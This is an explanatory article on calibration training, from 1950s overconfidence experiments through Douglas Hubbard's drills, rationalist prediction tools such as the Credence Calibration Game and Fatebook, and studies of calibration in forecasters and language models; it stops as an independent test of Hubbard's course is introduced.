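# Calibration training: Douglas Hubbard's exercises and their use by rationalist and AI forecasters

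## From overconfidence research to Hubbard's drills, 1950s to 2007

Calibration training is practice in stating confidence that matches how often one is right. Trainees answer questions, attach a probability to each answer and compare those probabilities with their results. Claims made with 90% confidence should come true about nine times in ten. American psychologists ran the first versions in the 1950s, and for decades the work stayed mostly in laboratories. In his 2007 book *How to Measure Anything*, the management consultant Douglas Hubbard presented the training to business readers as a short set of drills. Readers of the forum LessWrong later adopted the training from him.

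A person's credence in a statement is the probability they give it. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) count a judge as calibrated if, over the long run, the share of true statements at each stated probability equals that probability. Someone is overconfident if only 70% of their 80% claims come true, and underconfident if 95% do. A single false claim made at 70% doesn't show that someone is poorly calibrated, so judging calibration takes a long series of answers.

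Calibration alone is of little use. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, give the example of a doctor who puts the chance of a boy at 50% before every birth. About half of all babies are boys, so the doctor is perfectly calibrated, but the parents learn nothing from the forecast. The doctor lacks resolution, also called discrimination, which is the ability to give different probabilities to cases that turn out differently.

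The Brier score measures both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is written as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. The doctor who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a second doctor says 90% for half of the births and 10% for the other half, and is right about the sex 80% of the time. That doctor is overconfident but still scores 0.17. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into the variability of the outcomes themselves, plus a penalty for bad calibration, minus a credit for resolution. For the second doctor the sum is 0.25 + 0.01 − 0.09, and calibration training aims to reduce the 0.01 penalty.

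### Overconfidence in the laboratory

Weather forecasters left the earliest good records. W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, attached a weight to each of 1,951 predictions and published the results in 1906. As Lichtenstein and colleagues recount, 98.5% of the predictions he marked "almost certain" came true, as did 78.7% of those he marked "doubtful". Rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau in 1967 and 1968 were off by an average of only three percentage points for the nearest forecast period. Murphy attributed this to the forecasters' years of experience with probabilities.

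Most other people did much worse. *The Psychology of Confidence*, Perceptronics' final report on a research contract with the US Navy, gives a typical result in which people were 80% confident on average but got 65% of the answers right. People who said they were completely certain were wrong about one time in five.

In 1958, the psychologists P. A. and J. K. Adams tried to train people to match their confidence to their accuracy. Their subjects judged 156 pairs of words per session as synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and gave a confidence for each judgment. After each of five sessions, 14 people saw how their stated confidence compared with how often they were right. Later researchers call this performance feedback, as distinct from outcome feedback, which gives only the right answers. Thirteen of the 14 improved, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank by 48%. Among six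 people who saw only a tally of their own unscored responses, the gap grew by 36%.

In 1961 the Adamses reported a test of transfer, meaning improvement on a kind of question not covered in training. Eight people spent four days estimating the share of blue dots in a display, judging general statements true or false, and lifting weights blindfolded, all with feedback on their calibration. On the fifth day they judged word pairs and were better calibrated than eight people who had received no feedback. The evidence is thin because the groups were so small, and almost nobody followed it up for more than ten years.

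The exception was Stuart Oskamp, who in 1962 had psychology students tell psychiatric patients from medical ones by their personality-test profiles. He trained some of the students in calibration. Their average confidence fell from 78% to 74% while their accuracy stayed at 68%, and their calibration error fell from 0.15 to 0.11. He taught others four simple diagnostic rules. Their confidence stayed at 78% while their accuracy rose from 67% to 73%, and their calibration error fell from 0.17 to 0.10, a slightly larger drop than in the group trained in calibration. So people can look better calibrated because they have learned about confidence or because they have learned about the subject, which complicates any comparison between groups that differ in knowledge.

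People did even worse when asked for ranges. In 1969 Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students at Harvard Business School for a low and a high value for each of several unknown quantities, with a 1% chance that the truth lay below the low value and a 1% chance that it lay above the high one. The truth fell outside these ranges 46% of the time instead of 2%. Students who instead gave "astonishingly" low and high values still missed 38%. The middle ranges, which should have contained half of the true values, were also too narrow. Twice as many values fell outside them as inside, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on a statistics blog. Alpert and Raiffa added that telling everyone to widen the middle ranges would not work, because people and questions varied too much.

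They then gave new groups a full report on their first ten answers, with emphatic advice to set their extreme estimates further apart. Misses fell from 39% to 23% in two of the groups combined and from 21% to 9% in another. This was a real improvement, but the miss rates were still several times the 2% that the students' ranges were meant to allow.

Giving people more information did not eliminate overconfidence either. In 1973, T. A. Brown gave people past figures for each quantity he asked about, such as several years of the consumer price index. On 11 of his 14 questions, a range copied from the historical minimum and maximum would have contained the answer. His subjects' ranges missed the answer 42% of the time. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman attributed such narrow ranges to anchoring, in which people start from a single best guess and adjust too little in each direction. Lichtenstein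 and colleagues complained that the field had little theory beyond this. They considered overconfidence established for all but the easiest tasks and accepted that training could improve calibration somewhat.

### The training experiments of 1980

Two of the reviewers, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, then tested training properly in *Training for calibration* (1980). Trainees completed 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions each. For each question, they chose between two possible answers and gave a probability that their choice was right. After each session, according to Stone and Opel, the trainee received a personal calibration graph and a set of scores, and went over them with an experimenter for five to ten minutes.

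The training worked, but nearly all of the gain came after the first round of feedback, and the other ten sessions added little. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the subjects seemed to use probabilities appropriately on some tasks before any training. Resolution did not improve, as one would expect, since a graph of one's own overconfidence doesn't show which answers are right.

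The same year, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested 15 of their trainees, three months to a year after the training. *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980) compares their answers to 500 questions with those of 12 untrained people and eight experts. The experts were psychologists and assistants who had studied calibration, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. The untrained people claimed complete certainty on 22% of the questions and were right on 85% of those. The trainees claimed it on just under 10% and were right on 96% of those. The experts had overcorrected, averaging 68% confidence but getting 75% of the questions right.

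The trained group had the best calibration scores, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warn against reading much into that. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so every group has some level of difficulty at which it looks calibrated. The test happened to be about as hard for the trainees as their last round of training, so they may have just been lucky. They also adjusted to differences in difficulty no better than the untrained group did.

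Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) soon raised a more basic doubt in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, concluding that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced". They argue that a person with consistent probabilities will always expect to be calibrated if they learn each outcome before making the next judgment. Without that feedback, the person should expect to be calibrated only if the events seem independent to them. For example, ten forecasts that all depend on whether a recession comes can all be wrong even if the person's reasoning is sound.

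### Hubbard's drills

Hubbard had been teaching a course built on the 1980 experiments since the mid-1990s. A participant in a webinar his firm ran describes it, in *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, as essentially an abbreviated version of what Lichtenstein and Fischhoff did. But Hubbard had a new purpose, which was to have managers put ranges on the unknowns in a business decision, such as how many people a computer virus would affect, so that an analyst could feed those ranges into a simulation.

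Hubbard's course starts with a test of ten questions that call for a 90% interval, which *Calibrated Estimates*, a chapter of his book, defines as a range with a 90% chance of containing the correct answer. The questions include how fast a British steam locomotive went when it set the speed record in 1938, how old Charlie Chaplin was when he died, and what percentage of a square is covered by a circle of the same width. People don't need to know the answers, since someone who knows nothing about locomotives can give a very wide range and be perfectly calibrated.

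The trainee then gets ten true/false statements, such as that Napoleon was born on Corsica or that Mars is always farther from Earth than Venus. The trainee marks each one true or false and circles a confidence from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. The sum of the confidences is the number the trainee expects to get right. For example, five answers at 60%, three at 90% and two at 100% give an expected score of 7.7. A trainee who repeatedly scores 6 when expecting 7.7 is overconfident.

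After seeing the results, the trainee takes more tests and tries some techniques. One is to treat each end of a range as a separate question. A 90% interval leaves a 5% chance on either side, so the trainee should be 95% sure that the true value is above the lower bound and, separately, 95% sure that it is below the upper bound. Hubbard prints this above the two columns on the answer sheets of his longer tests. Older research gives the technique some support. In a 1975 experiment by Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards, people's ranges missed the true value 34% of the time when they named the extreme values themselves, but only 5% of the time when the experimenters supplied values and asked only for probabilities. Hubbard's trainees still choose each bound before they question it, so they may already have anchored on it to some extent.

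To counter anchoring directly, Hubbard has trainees start with an absurdly wide range and cut away values that are plainly impossible or very unlikely, stopping when the next cut begins to feel risky. If they adjust too little, the range ends up too wide instead of too narrow.

He also tells trainees to assume that their answer is wrong and to explain why. Perceptronics found this the most effective change to the task itself, whereas plain warnings against overconfidence did nothing. A later experiment under the same contract casts some doubt on this finding, because people gave reasons both for and against their answers and their performance did not improve.

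### The equivalent bet test

The best-known drill is a choice between two imaginary bets. A LessWrong summary of the book, also called *How to Measure Anything*, illustrates it with a question from the first test about the year Isaac Newton published his law of gravitation.

Say the trainee's 90% interval is 1670 to 1690. The trainee can try to win $1,000 either by betting that the true year falls inside the interval or by spinning a dial that pays out on 90% of its face. A trainee who would rather spin the dial must think the interval has less than a 90% chance of being right. It may really be a 65% or an 80% interval, so the trainee widens it, say to 1650 to 1710. A trainee who would rather bet on the interval must think its chance is above 90%, and narrows it. The trainee stops adjusting when the two bets seem equally good.

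(Hubbard's answer key gives 1685. Newton's *Principia* came out in 1687, so a historian who confidently wrote 1686 to 1688 would lose the point.)

The idea is much older than the course. In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti treated probability as only a person's degree of belief, so he needed a way to observe it. As Hubbard acknowledges in *How to Measure Anything Workbook* (2014), de Finetti used the price a person would pay for a contract that pays a fixed sum if the event happens. Someone who will pay at most 90 cents for a contract worth a dollar if it rains believes rain is 90% likely. Decision analysts later replaced the price with a reference lottery, a gamble with known odds to compare with the uncertain event. In the 1970s analysts at the Stanford Research Institute used a probability wheel, a disk with two coloured sectors of adjustable size. They kept the event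 fixed and adjusted the wheel until the client was indifferent between betting on the wheel and betting on the event. The size of the sector was then the client's probability. Hubbard instead fixes the wheel at 90% and has the client adjust the range of their estimate until they are indifferent.

All of this assumes that people's bets reflect their uncertainty better than their ranges do. G. F. Pitz tested something close to that in 1974, with only six subjects. He had them divide the possible values of each quantity into three parts that they considered equally likely, and a few days later offered them bets on the parts. Their middle ranges were too narrow, so they should have avoided betting on them, but they strongly preferred those bets. On Hubbard's test, people like that would have left their ranges alone or made them even narrower. In another experiment of the period, Hession and McCarthy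 urged people to check that their middle range held half of the probability, and most of those who made a correction narrowed the range. According to the LessWrong summary, even pretending to bet improves calibration. These experiments don't show whether it does so because of the comparison with the dial or because it makes people look at their range a second time.

### What ten questions can show

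Ten questions are very few. If a person's intervals each have the same chance of containing the truth, independently of one another, the binomial formula gives the likely scores:

| True hit rate of the "90%" intervals | 7 or fewer right | 8 right | 9 or 10 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (calibrated) | 7% | 19% | 74% |
| 70% | 62% | 23% | 15% |
| 50% | 95% | 4% | 1% |

The test is good at detecting severe overconfidence. A person whose intervals are right half of the time will score 9 or 10 about once in a hundred attempts. Milder overconfidence is harder to detect. Someone whose intervals are right 70% of the time scores that high on about 15% of attempts, while a perfectly calibrated person gets 7 or fewer about 7% of the time. A score of 8 is slightly more likely from the person at 70% than from the calibrated person. Hubbard tells his students that it is far easier to get 9 out of 10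 by luck than 90 out of 100. At a true rate of 70%, the chance of getting 90 or more out of 100 is below two in a million.

Repetition helps with this, as long as someone adds up the scores from all the tests. If a trainee keeps taking ten-question tests until one comes out at 9, that score mostly reflects the number of attempts rather than calibration.

### Hubbard's own evidence

Hubbard and Douglas Samuelson's 2014 article in *Analytics* magazine, *Explaining ‘How to Measure Anything’*, draws on data from more than 900 people. They claim that virtually everyone is extremely overconfident before training, and that people who say they are "90 percent certain" may be right less than 60% of the time. After about half a day of Hubbard's course, they say, some 80% are "nearly perfectly calibrated".

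The speed is believable, given how much of the learning in the 1980 study followed the first feedback. The 80% is harder to interpret because it depends on how many questions each person answered and how "nearly" is defined. If the rule were 9 or more correct on a single ten-question test, only 74% of perfectly calibrated people would qualify. The trainees also take their final test on the same sort of trivia they practised on minutes or hours earlier, but managers need to be calibrated on other kinds of questions.

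To show that training on trivia improves forecasting, Hubbard relies on a comparison from 1997. He trained analysts at the Giga Information Group, an IT research firm, and collected their probabilities for 20 predictions about the IT industry. Executives without the training judged the same predictions. Hubbard reports that the analysts were better at applying probabilities to real events. If the training caused the difference, it carried over to forecasting, which the laboratory studies had mostly failed to show.

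But Hubbard did not assign people to the two groups at random, and he has not published the data. Giga's analysts followed the industry for a living, so they may have been better calibrated than the executives from the start, just as Oskamp's students became better calibrated by learning more about their subject. Twenty predictions are also a small set, even if many people answer them, because one surprise in the market counts against everyone who failed to predict it. Lichtenstein and colleagues had warned in 1976 that putting a few items to many people can seriously bias the results. The comparison is a reason to run a proper trial with a control group. Kelly and Mandel later tested Hubbard's course independently, but they did not run such a trial and instead compared the same intelligence analysts before and after the training.

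## Calibration games and prediction logs among rationalists and effective altruists

Rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities, took up calibration practice around 2010. Rationalists gather around the forum LessWrong and try to reason better, in particular by treating beliefs as probabilities. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do the most good with their money and careers. Both groups like to put numbers on uncertain claims, and a stranger's 80% is hard to use without knowing how often that person's 80% claims come true. Effective altruists also had to decide on grants. For example, staff at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had given one criminal justice campaign a 20% chance of success.

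LessWrong readers met Hubbard's drills through a summary of his book and a shorter post, *[LINK] How to calibrate your confidence intervals*, which explains the equivalent bet test and how to start from an absurdly wide range. Its writer had heard that few people at LessWrong or the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs reasoning workshops, knew the method. A CFAR staff member replied that several colleagues had already read at least part of the book. The post slightly oversold the drills by promising near-perfect estimates for 90% of trainees, when Hubbard claims about 80%. It also told readers to practise until they reached 100% accuracy, though someone whose 90% intervals never miss is underconfident.

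One commenter preferred a two-player game he had learned from the researcher Paul Christiano. The first player gives a 50% interval for an unknown quantity, and the second bets that the truth lies either inside or outside it. This is the equivalent bet test with a real opponent, who will exploit an interval that is too narrow or too wide. The game also takes fewer questions to reveal miscalibration. A calibrated person's 90% intervals will all be right in 12% of 20-question rounds, so a perfect score is only weak evidence of underconfidence. Twenty 50% intervals can show a large error in either direction.

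### Fast and slow feedback

Rationalists and effective altruists built trivia drills, which show players within seconds whether they were right, and prediction logs, where people record forecasts about their own work, politics or anything else and then wait for the outcome.

The difference in speed matters because calibration takes many answers to measure. Suppose someone's 80% claims come true 70% of the time in the long run. After 64 such claims, the expected shortfall is only about twice the standard error. A trivia player can answer that many questions in an evening, while someone who logs one 80% prediction a week needs more than a year.

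Trivia players practise only one step, turning a feeling of confidence into a probability. Someone else has written the question and made sure it has a clear answer. People who keep prediction logs have to do that work themselves, and they also find out how their hopes and plans distort their forecasts. Their records are harder to interpret, though, because they choose what to predict and can often influence the result.

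### The Credence Calibration Game

In spring 2012, Andrew Critch, Alexei Andreev and Zachary Alethia made a trivia game for CFAR. Players choose between two answers and click a confidence level from 50% to 99%. CFAR used the game in its workshops, according to Critch's overview, *The Credence Calibration Game, by CFAR*. Three Berkeley professors, including the physicist Saul Perlmutter, used it in a course on scientific thinking.

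The software generates questions from lists, such as which of two people on a list of the ten richest in 2011 was richer. The designers wanted players to think about what they knew rather than how a quiz writer might try to trick them. They also included topics that many players feel they know nothing about, because people can often use related knowledge to get 60% or 70% of such questions right.

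The score for each question is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the player gave to the true answer. A player who says 80% gains 68 points if right (p = 0.8) and loses 132 if wrong (p = 0.2). The points measure, in hundredths of a bit, how much information the player's answer would have given someone who started at 50–50.

| Stated confidence | Points if right | Points if wrong | Average for a player who is right 70% of the time |
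|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | +26 | −32 | +9 |
| 70% | +49 | −74 | +12 |
| 80% | +68 | −132 | +8 |
| 90% | +85 | −232 | −10 |
| 99% | +99 | −564 | −100 |

A player who says 90% but is right 70% of the time averages 0.7 × 85 − 0.3 × 232, or about −10 points a question. The same player would average about +12 by saying 70%, without knowing anything more. The game uses a proper scoring rule, which means that people get the best expected score by stating their real credence.

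Simpler rules fail this test. If a 90% answer won or lost 40 points and a 60% answer won or lost 10, players would do best to claim 99% whenever they lean even slightly towards an answer. Critch also considers doubling the losses and says that players would then do best by being "very slightly dishonest", but this understates the problem. Under those numbers, a player who is more than two-thirds sure would do best to claim 99%, and everyone else to say 50%.

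The game also shows players a chart of how often they were right at each confidence level, and some LessWrong users admitted that they played to straighten the chart. After too many misses at 70%, a player can easily raise that bar to the right height by entering 70% for a few answers they are sure of. The chart doesn't reveal this, but it lowers the player's score, because each of those answers earns 49 points instead of 99.

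Practice did not help everyone. One British player was underconfident after 200 questions, getting 88% right when he claimed 80% or 90% confidence. After 400, his results were much the same, and he called himself a slow learner.

### Calibrate Your Judgment and the Practical rule

Open Philanthropy wanted a larger trivia trainer for its staff. The employee in charge of improving its forecasts had practised on an earlier game and then attended a webinar run by Hubbard's firm. There he watched two beginners start out grossly overconfident and finish with a perfect result on the last set of questions. He found this inspiring, though two people's scores on one short set are weak evidence. In October 2016 Open Philanthropy announced that it was paying for an app, which it later released free to the public as "Calibrate Your Judgment".

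The app has thousands of questions, on subjects from politics to reading correlations off a scatter plot. Open Philanthropy conceded that a bigger budget could have made it more engaging. After complaints, it removed hundreds of badly worded questions from the app's interval training. Such questions are especially harmful in calibration training because the app tells a player who misreads one that their range was too narrow.

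Greenberg, the app's lead developer, explains in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) why he did not use a standard scoring rule. In his tests, users expected to gain points when they were right, lose points when they were wrong and get zero for a pure guess. Under the quadratic rule, a close relative of the Brier score, someone who is 70% sure of the wrong answer still gains a little. The usual logarithmic rule never gives more than zero points, and it deducts infinitely many from someone who is certain and wrong. Greenberg worried that a few enormous losses would make learners afraid of ever being confident.

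Greenberg's "Practical" rule starts from the logarithmic rule and subtracts the score of a random guess, so that guessing scores zero. He then caps confidence at 99% and rescales so that the best possible answer scores 10 points. For a question with two options, the score is 10 × log(2p) / log(1.98), and the worst possible answer loses about 57 points. This is the Credence Calibration Game's rule divided by 9.9, so the older game had already solved the problem for two-option questions. Greenberg's rule also handles questions with more options. With four, the zero point moves from 50% to 25%.

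Greenberg gave up on a proper scoring rule for intervals because such rules can take points away even when the interval contains the truth, and they heavily penalise people who admit ignorance by giving a very wide range. His replacement gives the most points when the truth falls in the middle of a narrow interval and roughly none when it falls at the edge.

Greenberg's formula can give more points for an interval that is too wide than for an honest one. If someone's uncertainty about a date follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 years, their honest 90% interval is about 33 years wide and averages about 5.2 points. An interval 50 years wide averages about 5.6, although it's really a 99% interval. Most beginners give ranges that are too narrow, so a push towards wider ones may help them at first. But someone who kept trying to maximize their points would end up underconfident.

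### Quantified Intuitions

Sage, a small nonprofit that Eli Lifland, Aaron Ho and Misha Yagudin founded in 2022, tried to get fast feedback on real forecasting questions. It had planned to run a forecasting platform for research on high-impact problems, but its founders struggled to write questions that would resolve clearly and also address the main disagreements in AI governance. They turned to practice tools, partly because many effective altruists still said "likely" or "plausible" rather than give a number.

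Their site, Quantified Intuitions, has a trivia game and a second app for "pastcasting", in which users forecast events that have already happened, so they can check their answers at once instead of waiting months. The method only works if users have not heard the result, and it can teach habits that suit only one set of questions. Olli, who tried both Open Philanthropy's app and Sage's questions, reports in the LessWrong post *Takeaways from calibration training* that he consistently expected too many events to happen. He recalled that only 35% to 40% of questions on the forecasting site Metaculus resolve as true. Someone who learns to lower every estimate for that reason will do better at pastcasting, but not necessarily at predicting whether their own project will finish on time.

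### PredictionBook and Fatebook

PredictionBook, the first widely known prediction log among rationalists, reached LessWrong in October 2009. Users entered a statement, a date and a probability, and other people could add their own estimates. After the date passed, someone marked the statement right or wrong, and the site charted how often each user's predictions came true at each level of confidence.

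Few people used it regularly. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, its heaviest user, wrote in *Prediction Markets* that he had entered 1,628 of the site's 4,258 predictions. Only 383 of his had come due and been judged, which shows that even an enthusiast gets feedback slowly from a log. He found he had been overconfident when he assigned probabilities above 95% and underconfident between 60% and 90%.

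Most of the lessons Gwern reports concern things other than calibration. He found that many of his beliefs were too vague to judge. He also kept underestimating how long his own projects would take, even though he knew this was a common mistake. In 2011 he gave a 3% chance to someone living to 130 by 2025, then worked out that this person would already have to be 116, when the oldest person alive was 115. Trivia players don't have to check forecasts against the present in this way. Gwern calls these lessons subjective impressions, and he did not notice predictions helping him keep his resolutions.

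PredictionBook lasted until its owner, the Australian company Bellroy, ran short of programmers who could maintain it. In the GitHub thread *Notice of related project* (2023), the developer adam-binks told the maintainers about his new site, Fatebook. The head of the maintenance team called Fatebook a "delightful successor" and urged users to move. The team archived PredictionBook's code in January 2024.

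Fatebook, which now belongs to Sage, takes less effort to use. Users type a question and a probability, press enter, and get an email when it is time to record the answer. Some people hesitated to enter forecasts about their health or relationships in PredictionBook. Fatebook addresses this by making predictions private by default, although the data is still stored on someone else's server. Fatebook calculates a Brier score, draws a calibration chart and imports old PredictionBook records. It also works inside Slack and Discord, and a volunteer has written an Android app.

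AI safety researchers were among Fatebook's early users. One team in MATS, an AI safety training programme, added the tool to its Slack workspace. The team had previously used PredictionBook to forecast the results of its experiments on the inner workings of neural networks, but found it so clumsy that a planned review of those forecasts was late. Such forecasts suit a prediction log because the answer comes within weeks and the researchers care about it.

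Predictions about personal goals are worse data on calibration because the forecaster can influence the outcome. One user reported entering a high probability that he would finish a task by the end of the day, and then usually finishing it to protect his Brier score. This may be a good way to overcome procrastination, but it means his score partly reflects his willpower.

In *Introducing Fatebook*, the developer hoped that people would use the tool for things such as monthly reviews and career decisions, and that this would lead to better decisions. In a funding request on Manifund, a site where charitable projects raise money, Sage reported $1.1 million in funding from Open Philanthropy. It also said that one way the project could fail was by not finding evidence for the uncertain parts of its theory of change.

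### Doubts about trivia

Some rationalists doubted that trivia practice was worth much time. One LessWrong user thought the Credence Calibration Game was fun enough to play for an hour or two, but worth serious effort only if the skill transferred to other questions or if a person's job involved a lot of probabilities. Another recalled someone at CFAR describing calibration as a niche skill. Gwern thought trivia exercises "only take you so far".

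Critch argued that calibration skills may transfer because the world varies much more than the people judging it. Someone may never face the same question twice, but their feelings of confidence and doubt recur, and they can learn how reliable those feelings are. The argument is sensible, and the 1980 trainees did carry some of their improvement over to related tasks, but Critch presented it only as a hope and invited social scientists to test it.

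After about 500 practice questions, Olli was well calibrated: 75% of the answers he gave with 80% confidence were right, as were 56% of those he gave with 60% confidence. But he felt less well calibrated whenever he changed the type of question, and needed practice and feedback to recover. He also had trouble with probabilities above 90%. He once gave only a 90% chance that he still had peanut butter at home, even though he had eaten some a few days earlier and would have remembered finishing it.

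He made about 100 predictions about his daily life. Of the ten he gave a two-thirds chance, only three came true. He dismissed bad luck as the explanation because a calibrated person would do that badly only 2% of the time. But he had picked out the worst of several probability levels after seeing the results. If he used eight levels, a calibrated person would have about a one in seven chance of doing that badly on at least one of them.

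### Language models in the same game

Language models are often overconfident too, and researchers can test them on thousands of questions. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had four models play a version of Critch's game with 50 questions about common misconceptions. They then tested the models, without retraining them, on new questions about academic subjects, trivia and school mathematics. Before each question, they inserted a record of the game with every score and a running verdict such as "overconfident".

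The record reduced the average calibration error from 0.311 to 0.279. Telling the models to reason step by step, without the game, reduced it much further, to 0.166, and combining the two reduced it to 0.130. Reasoning also raised the share of correct answers from 64% to 78%, so the models looked better calibrated partly because they were right more often, like Oskamp's students who learned diagnostic rules.

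Fang and colleagues also tried a linear scoring rule, which they wrongly describe as proper. It is essentially the first rule that Critch rejected, under which players should claim the highest confidence whenever they are more likely right than wrong. The models were almost as well calibrated under this rule. They therefore seem to have responded to the record of their hits and misses rather than to the incentive the rule created.

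Other researchers have trained models to state their confidence more accurately, with mixed results on new subjects. Yax and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten models to predict whether they would answer correctly. On questions close to the training material, the models' confidence matched their accuracy. On other questions, it depended on how consistently they gave the same answer, so a model that always made the same mistake would stay confident. However, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model trained only on mathematics became better calibrated on obscure factual questions, even though it got very few of them right.

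In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) found that the benefits of training carried over to new subjects better than to new tasks. They trained some models to give a numerical confidence in a single answer and others to choose which of two questions they were more likely to get right. A model with a reliable measure of its own uncertainty should be able to do both. Training on numerical confidence lowered GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error on school mathematics from 0.75 to 0.04 and helped somewhat in law and medicine, but it did not reliably make the model better at comparing questions. Training on comparisons did not improve its numerical confidence either. Training on both tasks improved both in GPT-4.1-mini, but a Llama model trained the same way gave better numbers and compared questions less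 well than one trained on comparisons alone.

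## Tests of whether the training works, lasts and transfers

Psychologists asked whether people who learn to state their confidence well on one task also do so on another, before others began asking the same about language models. A trainee can improve on the questions used in training but stay overconfident about a different subject. They can also improve at giving ranges but not at judging true/false statements, or lose the skill within weeks. Studies since 2000 have mostly tested for one or two of these problems at a time, which explains some of their apparent disagreements.

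Stone and Opel gave some people performance feedback and gave others information about the subject of the questions. Performance feedback reduced overconfidence but, as in the 1980 experiments, did not improve discrimination.

### An hour of training before a forecasting tournament

The largest trial took place in a forecasting tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Volunteers gave probabilities for world events, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012. One of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its forecasters to receive training or not. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the first two years, when the training took about 45 minutes.

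In the first year, among people who worked alone, those with training in probability scored 0.40 on forecasts made in the first week of a question, and those without it scored 0.44. (The tournament's Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so they are double those used so far.) In the last week, when the answers were easier to predict, the scores were 0.29 and 0.31. Over the project's four years, training improved scores by 6% to 12%.

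Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, looked at calibration in particular, using almost 500,000 forecasts from 2,860 people over three years. They took the outcome each person thought most likely and compared the probability given to it with how often it happened:

| Group | Average confidence | Share right | Overconfidence (points) |
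|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| In teams, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| In teams, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training roughly halved overconfidence among people working alone. About two-thirds of the reduction came from lower confidence and the rest from being right more often. Forecasts made with 100% confidence came true only 84% of the time, less often than those made with 95% confidence, and this drop appeared in the trained groups too.

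These results are weak evidence about calibration drills alone, because the training also taught other methods. Its drill was a short knowledge test on which people stated their confidence and then saw how accurate they had been. In the other lessons, they learned to start from how often similar events had happened in the past, to average several opinions and to use statistical models. Mellers and colleagues found that training improved resolution as well as calibration. The other lessons probably caused the improvement in resolution, since performance feedback alone had not improved it in 1980 or 2000. In the project's fourth year, trained forecasters who said they had used comparisons with similar past events were also more accurate than those who named none of the taught principles. Moore and colleagues concede that they cannot tell which parts of the training helped.

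### From trivia to the trainee's own subject

Companies that pay for calibration training want better estimates about their own business, but writing a separate course for every specialism is expensive. The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, faced this problem with cost estimates for US defence projects. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Expert Judgment* (Goldenson and Stoddard, 2013) describes training sessions the institute ran in 2012 using some of Hubbard's questions.

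Fourteen people took four tests of 20 general-knowledge questions. The median participant's 90% intervals contained the answer 40% of the time on the first test and 80% on the fourth. In another set of tests, 29 people answered questions about software projects, such as how many lines of code a program had, and the median rose from 10% to 70%. However, from the second software test onwards, the researchers also supplied more facts about each project and a table of similar ones, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement on those tests came from better calibration. There was also no untrained group for comparison.

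Seven people attended the general session and then the software session a day later. They gave wider ranges than seven colleagues who attended only the software session. They also had higher hit rates on all three software tests, but the difference was statistically significant on only one. This is weak evidence that the training carried over. One of the seven described going back to "my bad habits for the first test" and then remembering to widen their ranges.

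The software trainees were asked how they had matched their ranges to their knowledge. Seventeen said they had simply widened the ranges, and only six said they had used the equivalent bet test, although the instructors had discussed it with them.

Babadimas, Boras and colleagues at the University of Adelaide tested transfer more directly in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (2019). They recruited 54 students and recent graduates in petroleum engineering and asked them for 80% intervals. After a first general-knowledge test, they emailed 25 of the participants a document with their calibration curve, their intervals plotted against the true answers, and advice on widening the intervals. Everyone then took a second general-knowledge test and a test on petroleum engineering.

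The trained group's hit rate on general knowledge rose from 42% to 59%, well above the control group's. On petroleum engineering it reached 50%, about the same as the control group's. But the trained group had started slightly lower than the control group, so 50% was a significant improvement on its own first result. About half of the gain carried over to petroleum engineering when the trained group is compared with its own first result, and none when it is compared with the control group. Babadimas and colleagues call the evidence equivocal and suggest that some students did not realise the advice also applied to their own field. If so, a reminder might help.

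The design can't settle the matter because the researchers matched the two groups on their first scores instead of assigning people at random. They also moved two people from the trained group to the control group for failing a quiz on the training document, which left the trained group with the more attentive students.

In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) tested whether general drills improve real forecasts. They had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more challenging training in the app modestly reduced overconfidence and improved Brier scores. The app used no instructor or teaching materials and, unlike the tournament training, included no lessons on base rates. The result is closer to what Hubbard claimed for his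 analysts at Giga than anything in the laboratory studies. But it depends on a matching analysis, which compares trained and untrained students who are similar on measured characteristics and can miss other differences. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treat the finding as a proof of concept.

### A test of Hubbard's own course

Canada's defence research agency ran the independent test of Hubbard's course, reported in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024). One of the country's intelligence organisations had already used the course and wanted to know whether it worked. Kelly and Mandel bought licences at the normal price and had no financial ties to Hubbard's firm.

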